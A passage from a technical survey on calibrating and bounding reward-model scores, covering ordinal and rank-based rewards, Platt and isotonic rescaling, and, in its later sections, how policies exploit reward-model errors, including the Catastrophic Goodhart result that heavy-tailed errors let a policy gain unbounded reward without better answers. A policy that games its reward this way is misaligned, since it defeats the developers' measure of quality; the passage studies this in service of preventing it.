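| Helpfulness regression, then pairwise loss with a margin | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness regression, then pairwise loss multiplied by preference strength | 93.7 |
| The 93.7 model with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |

The best regression model and the best purely pairwise model differ by 0.3 points, and the choice of test pairs alone could move each score by about half a point. The paper concludes that the format of the labels matters little as long as training uses the strength of the preferences. The model trained with the plain pairwise loss, which ignores strength, scored 1.5 points below the regression model. It did better on reasoning (97.9 against 95.8) but worse on hard chat (80.3 against 84.2) and safety (90.5 against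 94.6).

Combining the two kinds of label gave the best result. The researchers trained a model to predict helpfulness, then trained it further with the pairwise loss multiplied by preference strength. They then raised the result from 93.7 to 94.1 by moving the weights further in the direction the pairwise stage had moved them. They searched for the best distance to two decimal places, so some of this gain may be luck.

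RewardBench is a limited measure of small differences between models. GPT-4 supplied some of the labels in its hard-chat category. The combined model came within 2.2 points of a leading competitor on the human-labelled parts of that category but trailed by 11 to 19 points on the parts labelled by GPT-4. The researchers suspect that the competitor had learned from data labelled by GPT-4.

The combined method does not keep scores on the rating scale. The regression model's predictions typically stay between 0 (not helpful) and 4 (perfectly helpful). After the pairwise stage and the extrapolation, scores on RewardBench answers ranged from −33.5 to 2.65. The pairwise loss does not fix the offset, so scores can drift from the scale set by regression.

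The paper calls the regression scores well calibrated because they stay in range and each value has a stated meaning. This is a weaker claim than saying that the scores match observed frequencies. RewardBench tests neither claim, because it only checks which of two answers scores higher.

The researchers recommend regression for filtering data, where a developer may want to keep every answer above a fixed score, and pairwise models for policy training. They used the combined model to train a policy with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, and the policy's score on the Arena Hard benchmark rose from 55.7 to 85.0. The algorithm compared each answer's reward with the average for three other answers to the same prompt, so any offset for that prompt cancelled, which is why this kind of policy training doesn't need an absolute scale.

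They also trained models to read both answers and write a justification before naming the better one. The best model that wrote justifications scored 88.1, while one trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0. Neither model assigns scores to individual answers.

### Training both objectives at once

*HelpSteer2-Preference* uses the two objectives in turn. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, trains them together. Both the pairwise score and the ratings for several attributes come from the same hidden representation. In outline, the loss is

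L = pairwise loss + λ × squared errors of the predicted ratings

where λ sets the weight of the ratings. Because the rating loss stays active throughout, the developer keeps a set of scores on the original scale alongside the pairwise score.

The paper mainly addresses reward hacking on prompts unlike the reward model's training data. It finds that existing remedies work poorly on such prompts and that ratings of separate attributes help. A policy can often raise a single overall score through one superficial feature, but raising several specific ratings this way is harder. Good ratings are scarce, however, so a model trained on them alone may score answers poorly. The paper reports that adding pairwise data improves the predicted ratings, and that the ratings make the pairwise score harder to exploit. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on both kinds of data outperformed a 70-billion-parameter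 baseline.

The two objectives are compatible because accurate ratings imply accurate gaps. If the predicted ratings of two answers are each wrong by at most 0.5, the predicted gap is wrong by at most 1. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model can predict the gap perfectly and still rate both answers 10 points too high. Comparisons can improve the representation that both outputs share, but only the ratings determine how high the scores are overall.

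### A distribution over rating levels

A predicted average rating doesn't show how certain the model is. The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model, which *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* introduces, instead gives a probability to each of nine rating levels. Its developers trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on about 130,000 examples from public preference data. To score an answer,

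1. a prompt presents the scoring criteria, the conversation and the answer, explains that 1–3 is bad, 4–6 normal and 7–9 good, and ends with "Score:";
2. the language model computes the probability of every possible next token, and the method keeps those for the digits 1 to 9 and rescales them to sum to 1;
3. the average of the nine levels, weighted by these probabilities, becomes the reward.

This method extends the yes-token score from two words to nine digits. The scale stops at 9 because a typical language model encodes each digit as one token but splits 10 into several. The reward always lies between 1 and 9, so subtracting 1 and dividing by 8 rescales it to the interval from 0 to 1.

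The training data can be ordinary comparisons. The method imagines drawing a level at random for each answer from its own distribution. The predicted probability that raters prefer A to B is the probability that A draws the higher level:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ_i p_A(i) × Σ_(j<i) p_B(j)

The loss is −log P for the recorded preference. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only three levels. If A has probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for levels 1, 2 and 3, and B has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then

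P = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.55

B draws the higher level 16% of the time, and they tie in the remaining 29%. The formula counts a tie as a failure to predict the preference. If the model assigns all its probability to a 9 for both answers, P is zero and the loss is infinite, so training pushes their scores apart even when both answers are excellent.

Moving a small amount of A's probability from level k to level k + 1 raises P by that amount times p_B(k). Training therefore shifts the preferred answer's probability toward higher levels and the rejected answer's toward lower ones. The average levels stay within the scale, but the logits behind the digit probabilities can still diverge, because a digit's probability reaches 1 only when its logit is infinitely far above the others.

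Comparisons also don't determine the level of the scores. The loss is zero if the model gives A a 9 and B an 8 with certainty, and it is also zero if the model gives A a 2 and B a 1 with certainty. The levels get their meaning from the prompt and from what the language model had already learned about such scales. In a test with 100 answers that experts had chosen as good and 100 they had chosen as bad, a 32-billion-parameter model trained only on comparisons generally scored the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below 5.

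### Bradley-Terry as a special case

The Bradley-Terry model follows from assuming that logistic noise is added to the gap between two answers' scores. This noise arises if each answer's score can be any real number and is the sum of the answer's fixed quality r and random noise from a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped with a longer tail on the right. If the noise is independent and has the same spread for both answers, the difference between their scores has a logistic distribution centred on r_A − r_B. When the scale of that logistic distribution is 1, A scores higher than B with probability σ(r_A − r_B).

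The proof uses the whole real line, so it doesn't cover the version with nine levels. That version can also represent circular preferences, which no set of Bradley-Terry scores can do. Suppose A is equally likely to draw 2, 4 or 9, B to draw 1, 6 or 8, and C to draw 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. But all three distributions have an average of 5, so the circle disappears when the developer reduces each one to a single reward.

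Replacing the ordinal loss with the ordinary pairwise loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered results modestly, by 1.1% to 2.1% across the benchmarks. Training took about the same time with either loss. Scoring took 2.1 minutes with the ordinal model and 5.5 minutes with the pairwise model, mainly because the pairwise model uses a separate scoring head, which standard software for running language models supports less well.

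The averaging in step 3 matters more. Using only the most probable digit lowered results by 8.7% to 17.5%, mostly because so many answers got the same score. The digit probabilities contain small differences between answers that are lost when only one digit is kept.

### Adding quality labels

To tie the levels to absolute quality, the researchers labelled answers as good, normal or bad. Their simplest method counts only those draws in which each answer falls within its labelled range. For a good answer paired with a bad one, this gives

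P = P(A draws 7, 8 or 9) × P(B draws 1, 2 or 3)

Raising answer A's score from 7 to 9 then brings no benefit, so training stops separating answers once their scores are in the right ranges. The final method, Region Flooding Tuning, widens the set of permitted draws into a triangle. Training then continues to push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected one's down, while still favouring the labelled ranges. The method can also use comparisons that have no quality labels, so only part of the data needs them.

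With this training, the two correct answers to the grammar question score 8.81 and 8.14. Both scores are in the good range, and the better answer still scores higher. With training on comparisons alone, they scored 8.08 and 6.76.

The labels for general data came mostly from GPT-4o, which scored each answer on several qualities. The researchers averaged these scores and divided the averages into the three ranges. They moved incorrect answers to "bad" where they could check them, as in mathematics and coding.

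The paper measures calibration with the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into ten groups by confidence, then averages the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of correct predictions, weighted by group size. For example, if 600 predictions have a confidence of 90% but are right 80% of the time, and the other 400 have a confidence of 60% but are right 55% of the time, the error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

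The researchers combined the nine levels into the three quality ranges and compared the predictions with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter models' results on RewardBench.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| Trained on comparisons | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| Trained on comparisons and quality labels | 90.9% | 5.2% |

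Comparisons alone removed more than half of the calibration error, and quality labels halved what was left. But GPT-4o helped produce both the training and test labels, so part of the improvement from quality labels may come from learning how GPT-4o labels answers. The calibration error also applies to the three ranges, so it doesn't show that a reward of 0.8 on the rescaled interval corresponds to any event that happens 80% of the time.

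On the usual RewardBench test, where a model must pick the better of two answers, the model trained on comparisons scored 91.3% and the one with quality labels 88.9%. The table has them in the opposite order. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the accuracies in the table may count answers placed in the correct range. If so, the quality labels improved absolute judgments on this benchmark but made the ranking of pairs somewhat less accurate.

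With quality labels, accuracy on a benchmark of verifiable answers rose from 66.1% to 67.3%. Results were weaker elsewhere, which the researchers attribute to noise in the GPT-4o labels. When six human experts labelled role-playing dialogues instead, the overall score on a role-playing test rose from 68.1% to 70.2%, compared with 66.3% for an ordinary pairwise model.

### What absolute labels cost

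Ratings depend on each rater's standards in a way that comparisons don't. Suppose a strict rater would give answer A a 2 and answer B a 1, while a lenient rater would give them a 4 and a 3. Both prefer A, but if the strict rater sees only A and the lenient one sees only B, B gets the higher rating. Having several people rate every answer reduces this problem, and so does having the same people rate both answers in a pair, as *HelpSteer2-Preference* did. Both methods make the labels more expensive.

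A coarse scale gives many answers the same score, but using the probability of each label recovers much of the lost detail. The ordinal paper tested this by training a classifier on the same comparisons and labels of good, normal or bad. Using only the most probable label as its output, the classifier averaged 54.3% across the benchmarks. Turning its three probabilities into a weighted score raised the average to 70.6%, and the full ordinal method reached 73.9%.

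Ratings and yes/no labels are less helpful near the top of the scale. Once nearly all of a policy's answers deserve the highest rating, the labels can't show which is best, but a comparison still can. A regression model fitted to these ratings isn't trained to separate such answers. The average over digit probabilities also has little room to rise, since an answer at 8.9 can gain at most 0.1. A sigmoid causes the same loss of detail at high raw scores, but here the loss begins in the labels.

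Averaging levels also assumes that they are evenly spaced. An improvement from 1 to 2 counts as much as one from 8 to 9, although the labels give no evidence that people value them equally. An answer that is certain to be a 5 gets the same reward as one that is equally likely to be a 1 or a 9. The ordinal paper suggests subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, which would favour the safer answer, but leaves this for future work.

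### Rewards from rubrics and automatic checks

Some bounded rewards come from programs or language models instead of human labels. A program can give a correct answer to a math problem 1 and a wrong answer 0. A language model can score a response between 0 and 1 on each item in a rubric, or list of criteria, and average the results. Both methods guarantee a reward between 0 and 1.

They appear often in the recent reinforcement learning research described above. For example, PAPO and the mathematics experiments of Zhou and colleagues both used rewards of 0 or 1 in 2026. These examples show that the practice is familiar, but not what share of developers follow it.

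A developer who has absolute scores can still train on pairwise preferences. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate the answers in each pair from 0 to 1 under five safety rules. They chose the rules separately for each pair from a pool of 100, favouring relevant rules on which the two answers differed most. They used the averages only to label the higher-rated answer as preferred, then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on these labels with the ordinary pairwise loss.

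This conversion discards the absolute information, so averages of 0.9 and 0.8 produce the same label as 0.9 and 0.1. The paper defines the second answer as preferred in a tie, which turns equal scores into an arbitrary preference. Training on only 1,000 pairs still raised the model's score on RewardBench's safety section from 92.7 to 95.1. Using all 100 rules gave 93.9, and asking GPT-4 directly for its preference gave 93.4. Most of the improvement came from prompts that a model should refuse, while accuracy on harmless prompts that sound dangerous fell from 96.4% to 93.2%.

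Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used the absolute score as the reward in a baseline for *THINKSAFE*. They trained a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, rewarding it with a safety score between 0 and 1 from a guard model, a language model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. A second reward of 0 or 1 covered the format. The average rate of harmful answers and needless refusals fell from 48.2% to 37.0%, and average accuracy on reasoning problems rose from 45.0% to 45.7%.

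A guard model's score is a learned yes/no judgment, so it can be wrong or overconfident, unlike a program that checks a sum, which measures correctness directly. In this experiment the reward apparently came from Llama Guard 3, which also counted the harmful answers in the tests. If the policy had learned to exploit the guard model's errors, this would not have shown up in those counts.

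## Calibrating scores after training

Rating every answer in a training set is expensive. A developer who already has a reward model trained on pairs can instead leave its weights unchanged and fit a separate function that maps its raw scores to the interval from 0 to 1. This can make the scores interpretable. If the function always rises with the raw score, it never changes which of two answers to a prompt scores higher, so it can't correct a wrong ranking.

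Developers can calibrate either the score of a single answer or the preference probability for a pair, which is computed from the difference between the two scores. To calibrate a single answer's score, they must first choose an event for it to predict, such as a rater calling the answer good.

### Testing preference probabilities

Developers can test preference probabilities with the expected calibration error, grouping pairs by predicted probability. If the test data always list the preferred answer first, the first answer wins 100% of the time in every group. *RewardUQ* (2026) avoids this by including every pair twice, once in each order, with opposite labels.

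A model that gives every pair 50% would still have a calibration error of zero on such data. The Brier score, which *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) also describes, penalises uninformative predictions. It is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. A model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25, while one that always predicts 90% or 10% and is right 90% of the time scores 0.09, although both are perfectly calibrated.

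In an early test at Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*) held out 35% of their comparisons and plotted the reward model's accuracy against the score gap Δ. Under perfect calibration the accuracy equals σ(Δ), so a gap of 2 should give 88%. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed this curve very closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident, with accuracy a little above σ(Δ). Training for only one pass through the data may have helped by keeping the gaps from growing further.

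The result applies only to pairs like those in the training data. Bai and colleagues had also dropped comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed the weakest available preference, so the test contained few near-ties. On a separate set of comparisons, their largest model made three confident errors, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance.

Bai and colleagues also report that calibration gets worse at high scores, citing a drop in accuracy when both answers score above a threshold. This is weak evidence of miscalibration, because two high-scoring answers usually have similar scores, and even a calibrated model should be less accurate on such pairs.

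*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of four answers. Each answer's chance of being best was computed as e^r, where r is the answer's score, divided by the sum of e^r over all four answers. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. The paper leaves open whether better calibration leads to better policies.

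It also proves that calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee calibration on longer rankings. In one example, all six orders of three answers are equally likely, but a model assigns probability 1/3 each to the orders 1-2-3 and 3-2-1, and 1/12 to each of the other four. The model's pairwise probabilities are all 50%, which is correct, but it gives answer 2 a 17% chance of being best when the true chance is 33%.

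### Logistic rescaling

If the preference probabilities are wrong, the simplest correction is logistic rescaling, also called Platt scaling. It replaces σ(Δ) with

σ(aΔ + b)

and chooses a and b to minimise the cross-entropy on held-out comparisons. For preference probabilities b should be 0, because swapping the two answers must turn a probability of p into 1 − p.

Pukdee and colleagues trained linear scoring heads that had average score gaps of around 10 but misordered 18% to 26% of test pairs. If every gap were exactly 10 and the model ordered 78% of pairs correctly, the best a would be 0.127, since σ(10 × 0.127) is about 0.78.

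In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) fitted a and b on half of the normal-difficulty pairs in RM-Bench, a reward-model benchmark, and tested them on the other half. The calibration error was 2.8% for their own model and 8.8% for ArmoRM, an older model. Because both halves came from the same benchmark, the test doesn't show how well the fit transfers to other data. The score gaps were also useful for deciding which pairs to send to a person or a stronger model. Discarding pairs with a gap below 0.2 raised accuracy from just under 80% to 87% and kept about half of the pairs.

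The same method can map a single answer's raw score r to σ(ar + b), with a and b fitted to answers labeled good or bad. With a = 0.5 and b = −2, for example, raw scores of 2, 4 and 6 become 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73. Fitting two parameters takes few labels, but if every good answer in the sample outscores every bad one, the best a is infinite, as with separable training pairs.

Using the same a and b for every prompt can't remove offsets between prompts. Peng and colleagues used the ROC-AUC to measure how much such offsets matter. It is the chance that a randomly chosen good answer outscores a randomly chosen bad one when the two may come from different prompts. Logistic rescaling with a positive a doesn't change the ROC-AUC, because it preserves the order of all scores. On 948 labelled answers from real conversations, models trained on pairs did clearly worse than WildReward, which was trained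 on four levels of user satisfaction. But the test labels came from the same procedure as WildReward's training labels, which gave it an advantage.

### Isotonic regression

Unlike logistic calibration, which fits a curve of fixed shape, isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of an answer being good never falls as its raw score rises. It finds the non-decreasing function that fits the labels with the smallest squared error. To compute it, a developer sorts the labelled answers by raw score and starts with each label as its own estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, the developer merges the two into a group and gives every answer in it the average of the group's labels, repeating this until the estimates never decrease.

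Suppose six answers, from lowest to highest raw score, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The second label is higher than the third, so both become 0.5. That is still higher than the fourth, so all three become 1/3. The fitted values are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1.

Isotonic regression produces a step function, which can capture patterns that a logistic curve can't. In the Preference as Reward experiments, once predicted win rates passed about 0.8, higher rates no longer indicated better answers. An isotonic fit could flatten there, whereas a logistic curve would keep rising towards 1. However, all answers on one step receive the same score, and a few labels can determine a whole step. In the example, two good answers are enough to give every higher raw score a 1. Isotonic regression therefore needs more labels than logistic rescaling, and a single fit for all prompts doesn't remove their offsets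 either.

### Ranking an answer among reference answers

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, calibrate each prompt separately and need no new labels. An answer's score becomes the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that it beats, with a tie counting as half:

C(x, y) = P(r(x, z) < r(x, y)) + ½ P(r(x, z) = r(x, y))

Here z is an answer that the reference model generates. Preference as Reward averages sigmoids over such answers, while this method scores each comparison as 1, ½ or 0.

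Suppose ten reference answers have raw scores of −3, −1, 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 2.5, 4, 6 and 9.

| Raw score of the new answer | Reference answers beaten | Rank score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5, plus one tie | 0.55 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.80 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 10 | 1.00 |

If we multiply all raw scores by 5, the new answer's score rises from 3 to 15, and the reference scores become −15, −5, 0, 2.5, 5, 10, 12.5, 20, 30 and 45. The new answer still beats seven of them, so its rank score is still 0.70, but the averaged sigmoid rises from 0.64 to 0.69. Applying any strictly increasing function to the raw scores leaves the rank unchanged, because every comparison has the same outcome. The rank therefore doesn't depend on the offset or scale of each prompt's scores.

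If ties are negligible, the rank scores of the reference model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. InfAlign calls the rank a calibrated reward, but it is the probability that the reward model scores an answer above a random reference answer, and people may disagree with the reward model. In the example, the answer with a raw score of 9.5 has a rank score of 1, but even if the raw scores were perfect Bradley-Terry scores, raters would prefer it to a random reference answer only 96% of the time.

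To show that raw scores need this correction, Balashankar and colleagues took 10 random prompts from a helpfulness dataset, generated 100 reference answers to each, and plotted the raw scores against their ranks. On most prompts the points were far from the line where score equals rank, as expected, since the pairwise loss doesn't require scores to equal ranks. More usefully, the plots showed that the deviation differed from prompt to prompt, so no single curve could correct the scores for all of them.

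### Training a policy on ranks

The training procedure has four steps:

1. For each training prompt, sample K answers from the reference model and sort their raw scores. The experiments used K = 100.
2. During policy training, score each new answer and find its rank among those K scores.
3. Transform the rank to suit the way people will use the policy.
4. Train with PPO and the usual KL penalty.

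If users will see a single sampled answer, step 3 can leave the rank as it is. The objective then matches that of Identity Preference Optimization with the reference model as the opponent and the reward model as the judge. The optimal policy gives an answer with rank u a weight proportional to e^(u/β). At β = 0.1, it beats the reference model 90% of the time, at a KL divergence of 1.3. At least at the optimum, a given β produces the same win rate and KL divergence for any prompt, reward model or reference model.

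Many developers sample n answers and keep the best, and replacing scores with ranks doesn't change which answer that is. InfAlign trains the policy to do well under this selection by using e^(tu) as the reward, where u is the answer's rank from 0 to 1 and t = 10 for the best of four answers. Raising the rank from 0.9 to 1 then adds about 55 times as much reward as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6. This favors occasional excellent answers over steady quality, since selection will discard the weaker ones. The reward is still bounded, and dividing both it and β by e^10 would limit it to at most 1 without changing the optimum. But it is steepest at the top, where Preference as Reward and the log-sigmoid are flattest, so training relies heavily on the reward model's ordering of the best answers.

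Balashankar and colleagues tested the method with Google's PaLM 2 models on helpfulness, harmlessness and summarisation data. They compared it with PPO on raw scores, Identity Preference Optimization, and two methods that train a policy to imitate best-of-n sampling. When each model's best of four answers was used, their policy's win rate against the reference model was up to 3% higher than the best competitor's on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summarisation. For harmlessness, they considered an attacker who samples four answers and keeps the worst, so they trained with −e^(−10u), which penalises low ranks most. This raised the win rate by up to 5%. When only one answer was sampled, training with the plain rank did better than the competitors on helpfulness and harmlessness and about equally well on summarisation.

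These are the largest differences, not averages. A larger PaLM 2 reward model judged the answers, and it agreed with human preferences only 76% to 78% of the time. It may share errors with the smaller reward model used to train the policy, because both were trained on the same datasets.

The paper also reports that misleading cues affect calibrated reward models less. When the preferred answers in training began with a fixed phrase and the test reversed this pattern, the calibrated models were more accurate than the uncalibrated ones. Converting scores to ranks can't have caused the higher accuracy, because it never reverses the order of two answers to the same prompt. Balashankar and colleagues mention training separate calibrated reward models, which may explain the difference.

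### What ranks cost

With K = 100 and 20,000 training prompts, the developer must generate and score 2 million extra answers once, before training. GRPO also samples many answers per prompt, but does so throughout training. When both methods used 100 answers per prompt, the plain rank and GRPO had similar win rates for single answers, while InfAlign's transformed rank did better when the best of four answers was chosen. Sampling in advance helps less for a filter on live traffic, because each new prompt needs its own reference answers.

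The number of reference answers also limits precision. InfAlign gives a bound on the largest error over all answers to a prompt, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

error ≤ √(log(2/δ) / (2K))

For δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.14 when K = 100 and 0.43 when K = 10. Halving the bound takes four times as many samples. Ranks near the top are the hardest to tell apart. Any answer that beats every sampled answer gets a score of exactly 1. With 100 samples, this happens 37% of the time for an answer with a true rank of 0.99 and 90% of the time for one with a true rank of 0.999.

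Ranks also don't show how much better one answer is than another. In the table, raw scores of 9.5 and 30 both become 1, while 3.9 and 4.1 would become 0.7 and 0.8. If the reference model's answers to a simple factual question are nearly identical, their ranks still spread from 0 to 1, so the policy receives as much reward for a trivial improvement as for a large one on another prompt. A rank is also a poor basis for a safety threshold, because a harmful answer to a dangerous request can score 1 if the reference answers are all slightly more harmful.

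### Correcting scores with Chatbot Arena ratings

A reward model can also favour the style of a particular chatbot, and ranking its scores would preserve that bias. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, correct it with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The site summarises the results as Elo ratings, which imply a win rate for any two chatbots, O and R:

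P(O beats R) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo_R − Elo_O)/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry model in different units, with about 174 Elo points to one point of raw score.

CHARM collects answers to the same 20,000 prompts from a chatbot that the reward model overrates and from a second chatbot for comparison. It then adds one offset to all of the overrated chatbot's scores, chosen so that the average of σ(Δ), where Δ is the overrated chatbot's score minus the other's, equals the win rate implied by the Arena ratings. Suppose Δ is 3.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −1.5 on four prompts, so the average predicted win rate is 65%. If the Arena ratings imply 50%, the offset is −1, and the gaps become 2.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −2.5, which reverses the preference on the third prompt.

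The offset depends on which chatbot wrote the answer, and a deployed reward model isn't given this information. CHARM therefore labels the answer with the higher adjusted score in each pair as preferred and trains the reward model further on these labels. Unlike the other methods in this section, CHARM changes the reward model itself. The new scores are still unbounded.

The main experiment compared Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, the overrated chatbot, with GPT-4o-mini. The mismatch in the table is the difference between the win rate predicted from the ratings and the Arena win rate, divided by the Arena win rate, for whichever chatbot the ratings favour. If the Arena implied an even match, a mismatch of 0.64 would mean a predicted win rate of 82% for that chatbot. The other columns give average accuracy on RM-Bench.

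| Reward model | Mismatch | Original | Further training, unadjusted labels | Further training, CHARM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.639 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| Mistral | 0.528 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| GRM | 0.508 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
| BTRM | 0.162 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 66.0 |

Skywork improved most on chat, from 68.7 to 73.9. Mistral gained no more than it did with unadjusted labels, and BTRM, which had the smallest mismatch, got slightly worse. Predicted win rates also moved closer to the Arena's for two chatbots that CHARM hadn't used.

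Matching one average doesn't make each pair's probability correct. The reward model's bias varied by prompt type, with a mismatch of 0.32 for mathematics and reasoning and 0.89 for factual questions. In the same test, Skywork scored 72.3 with a separate offset for each of six prompt types and 71.4 with a single offset. The new labels may also overcorrect. Emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in preferred answers as in rejected ones before the adjustment, and 0.6 times as often afterwards. The reward model may therefore learn to penalize emojis rather than give them no weight.

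### When the mapping goes stale

A logistic or isotonic curve describes the answers the developer fitted it on. Suppose 80% of those with a raw score of 4 were good. Once the policy has trained on the scores, more of its answers may reach 4 by exploiting errors in the reward model. The curve would still convert a score of 4 to 0.8, even if perhaps only 60% of the policy's answers with that score are good.

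Bai and colleagues observed this kind of drift in raw scores. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy using one of the two models. Both models' scores showed similar progress by the policy for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher average scores than the other. Any fixed curve that rises with the raw score would have turned these inflated scores into inflated probabilities.

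Ranks have a more stable meaning, since the reference answers don't change and a score of 0.9 always means that the reward model scores the answer above 90% of them. But as the policy improves, more of its answers beat all K reference answers and get the same top score. Drawing new reference answers from a recent version of the policy separates these answers again, though it changes what a score of 0.9 means.

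Developers can keep a logistic or isotonic curve current by labeling a fresh sample of the policy's answers and refitting the curve to those labels. With 400 labels, an estimated success rate of 80% has a standard error of 2 percentage points. Refitting works only while higher raw scores still tend to mean better answers. After that, developers need to retrain the reward model on new data. Over about five weeks, Bai and colleagues collected comparisons of their latest policies' answers and retrained both the reward models and the policies roughly every week.

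## What a bounded reward guarantees against reward hacking

Bounding the reward limits how much a policy can gain from any one of the reward model's errors, though it doesn't correct them. Without a bound, the gain can be so large that the KL penalty fails to prevent reward hacking. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the errors can be extreme enough, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model and giving answers that are, on average, no better than the reference model's.

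### Heavy and light tails

The result depends on how often the reference model's answers get extreme scores. Let P(r > t) be the chance that one of its answers scores above t. The scores are heavy-tailed if this chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential, which means that

e^(at) × P(r > t) → ∞ as t → ∞, for every a > 0

The normal distribution has light tails. If scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the chance of a score above 10 is about 10^−23. If the chance of a score above t is instead 1/t², the tail is heavy, and about one answer in a hundred scores above 10.

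Suppose the reference model's scores follow this second pattern, with 1 as the lowest score. The average score is then 2, and the answers above any threshold t have an average of 2t. Now build a policy that gives answers above t with probability 1/√t instead of 1/t², leaving the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. With p = 1/t² and q = 1/√t, its KL divergence from the reference model is

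q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

| Threshold t | Reference model: chance above t | Policy: chance above t | Policy's average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 22 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 10^−8 | 1% | 202 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−12 | 0.1% | 2,002 | 0.020 |
| 100,000,000 | 10^−16 | 0.01% | 20,002 | 0.003 |

The average score grows roughly as 2√t, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The reward minus the penalty therefore has no maximum, however large β is. In the last row, 9,999 of every 10,000 answers are the kind the reference model would have given anyway. If the extreme scores are errors, the true quality of the answers has hardly changed.

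Theorem 1 of the paper proves that such a policy exists for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average. Theorem 3 extends this to language models. Because a language model's reward depends only on the finished text, the model can reproduce any reweighting of whole answers by adjusting the probability of each token. If true quality is light-tailed, its average can't rise above the reference model's level as the KL divergence approaches zero.

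These theorems don't show that training would find such a policy. In the table's third row, the reference model gives an answer above the threshold once in a trillion attempts, so a training run would almost never sample one. Kwa and colleagues think it's more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both grow, which could still improve true quality.

### What light-tailed errors guarantee

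When scores are light-tailed, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the average score (Theorem 2). As the divergence shrinks to zero, the average returns to the reference model's. If the chance of a score above t were e^(−t) under the reference model, a policy that scored above 10,000 on 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of about 100, compared with 0.13 in the table.

Light tails alone don't make the policy better. To show when it does improve, Kwa and colleagues write the reward as V + X, the true quality plus an error. Theorem 4 states that if both are light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the average true quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches 0. The theorem also requires V and X to be independent, as the paper's discussion makes clear. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to

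e^((V + X)/β) = e^(V/β) × e^(X/β)

With independent errors, the policy therefore raises V exactly as it would if the reward contained no error.

Suppose true quality V and error X are normally distributed with standard deviations of 2 and 1. The optimal policy raises the average of each by its variance divided by β. With β = 1, true quality rises by 4 and the error by 1. With β = 0.1, they rise by 40 and 10, so four fifths of the gain is still real. However, the tails must be somewhat thinner than the theorem's wording suggests. A tail like e^(−t) counts as light, but it makes the average of e^(r/β) infinite when β is 1 or less, so no optimal policy exists.

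In a simulation, Kwa and colleagues drew true quality and error independently and kept the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 samples. With normally distributed errors, the chosen sample's true quality kept rising as the number of samples grew. With heavy-tailed errors, it usually rose at first and began to fall after 100 or 1,000 samples.

Independence appears to fail in real reward models, and weaker assumptions that seem sufficient often aren't. In one counterexample, true quality V has a standard normal distribution. Answers with V between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a variance of 4, and all others have no error. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but nearly all the answers with very high scores come from the middle range, because only those answers have large errors. The limit of true quality should be 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because answers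 at the top of that range need slightly less error to reach a given score. With either limit, true quality stops improving while the reward keeps rising.

### Measurements on open reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real scores have heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. No reward model's scores are heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because there are only finitely many texts of limited length. In practice, scores can be treated as heavy-tailed if a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well up to very large values.

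They first scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The smaller model's scores looked normally distributed, while Starling's were ambiguous, with a somewhat heavier tail. They then used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama 2 chat model, and these scores looked approximately normal. The second test is more relevant because policy training starts from a language model, not from random text.

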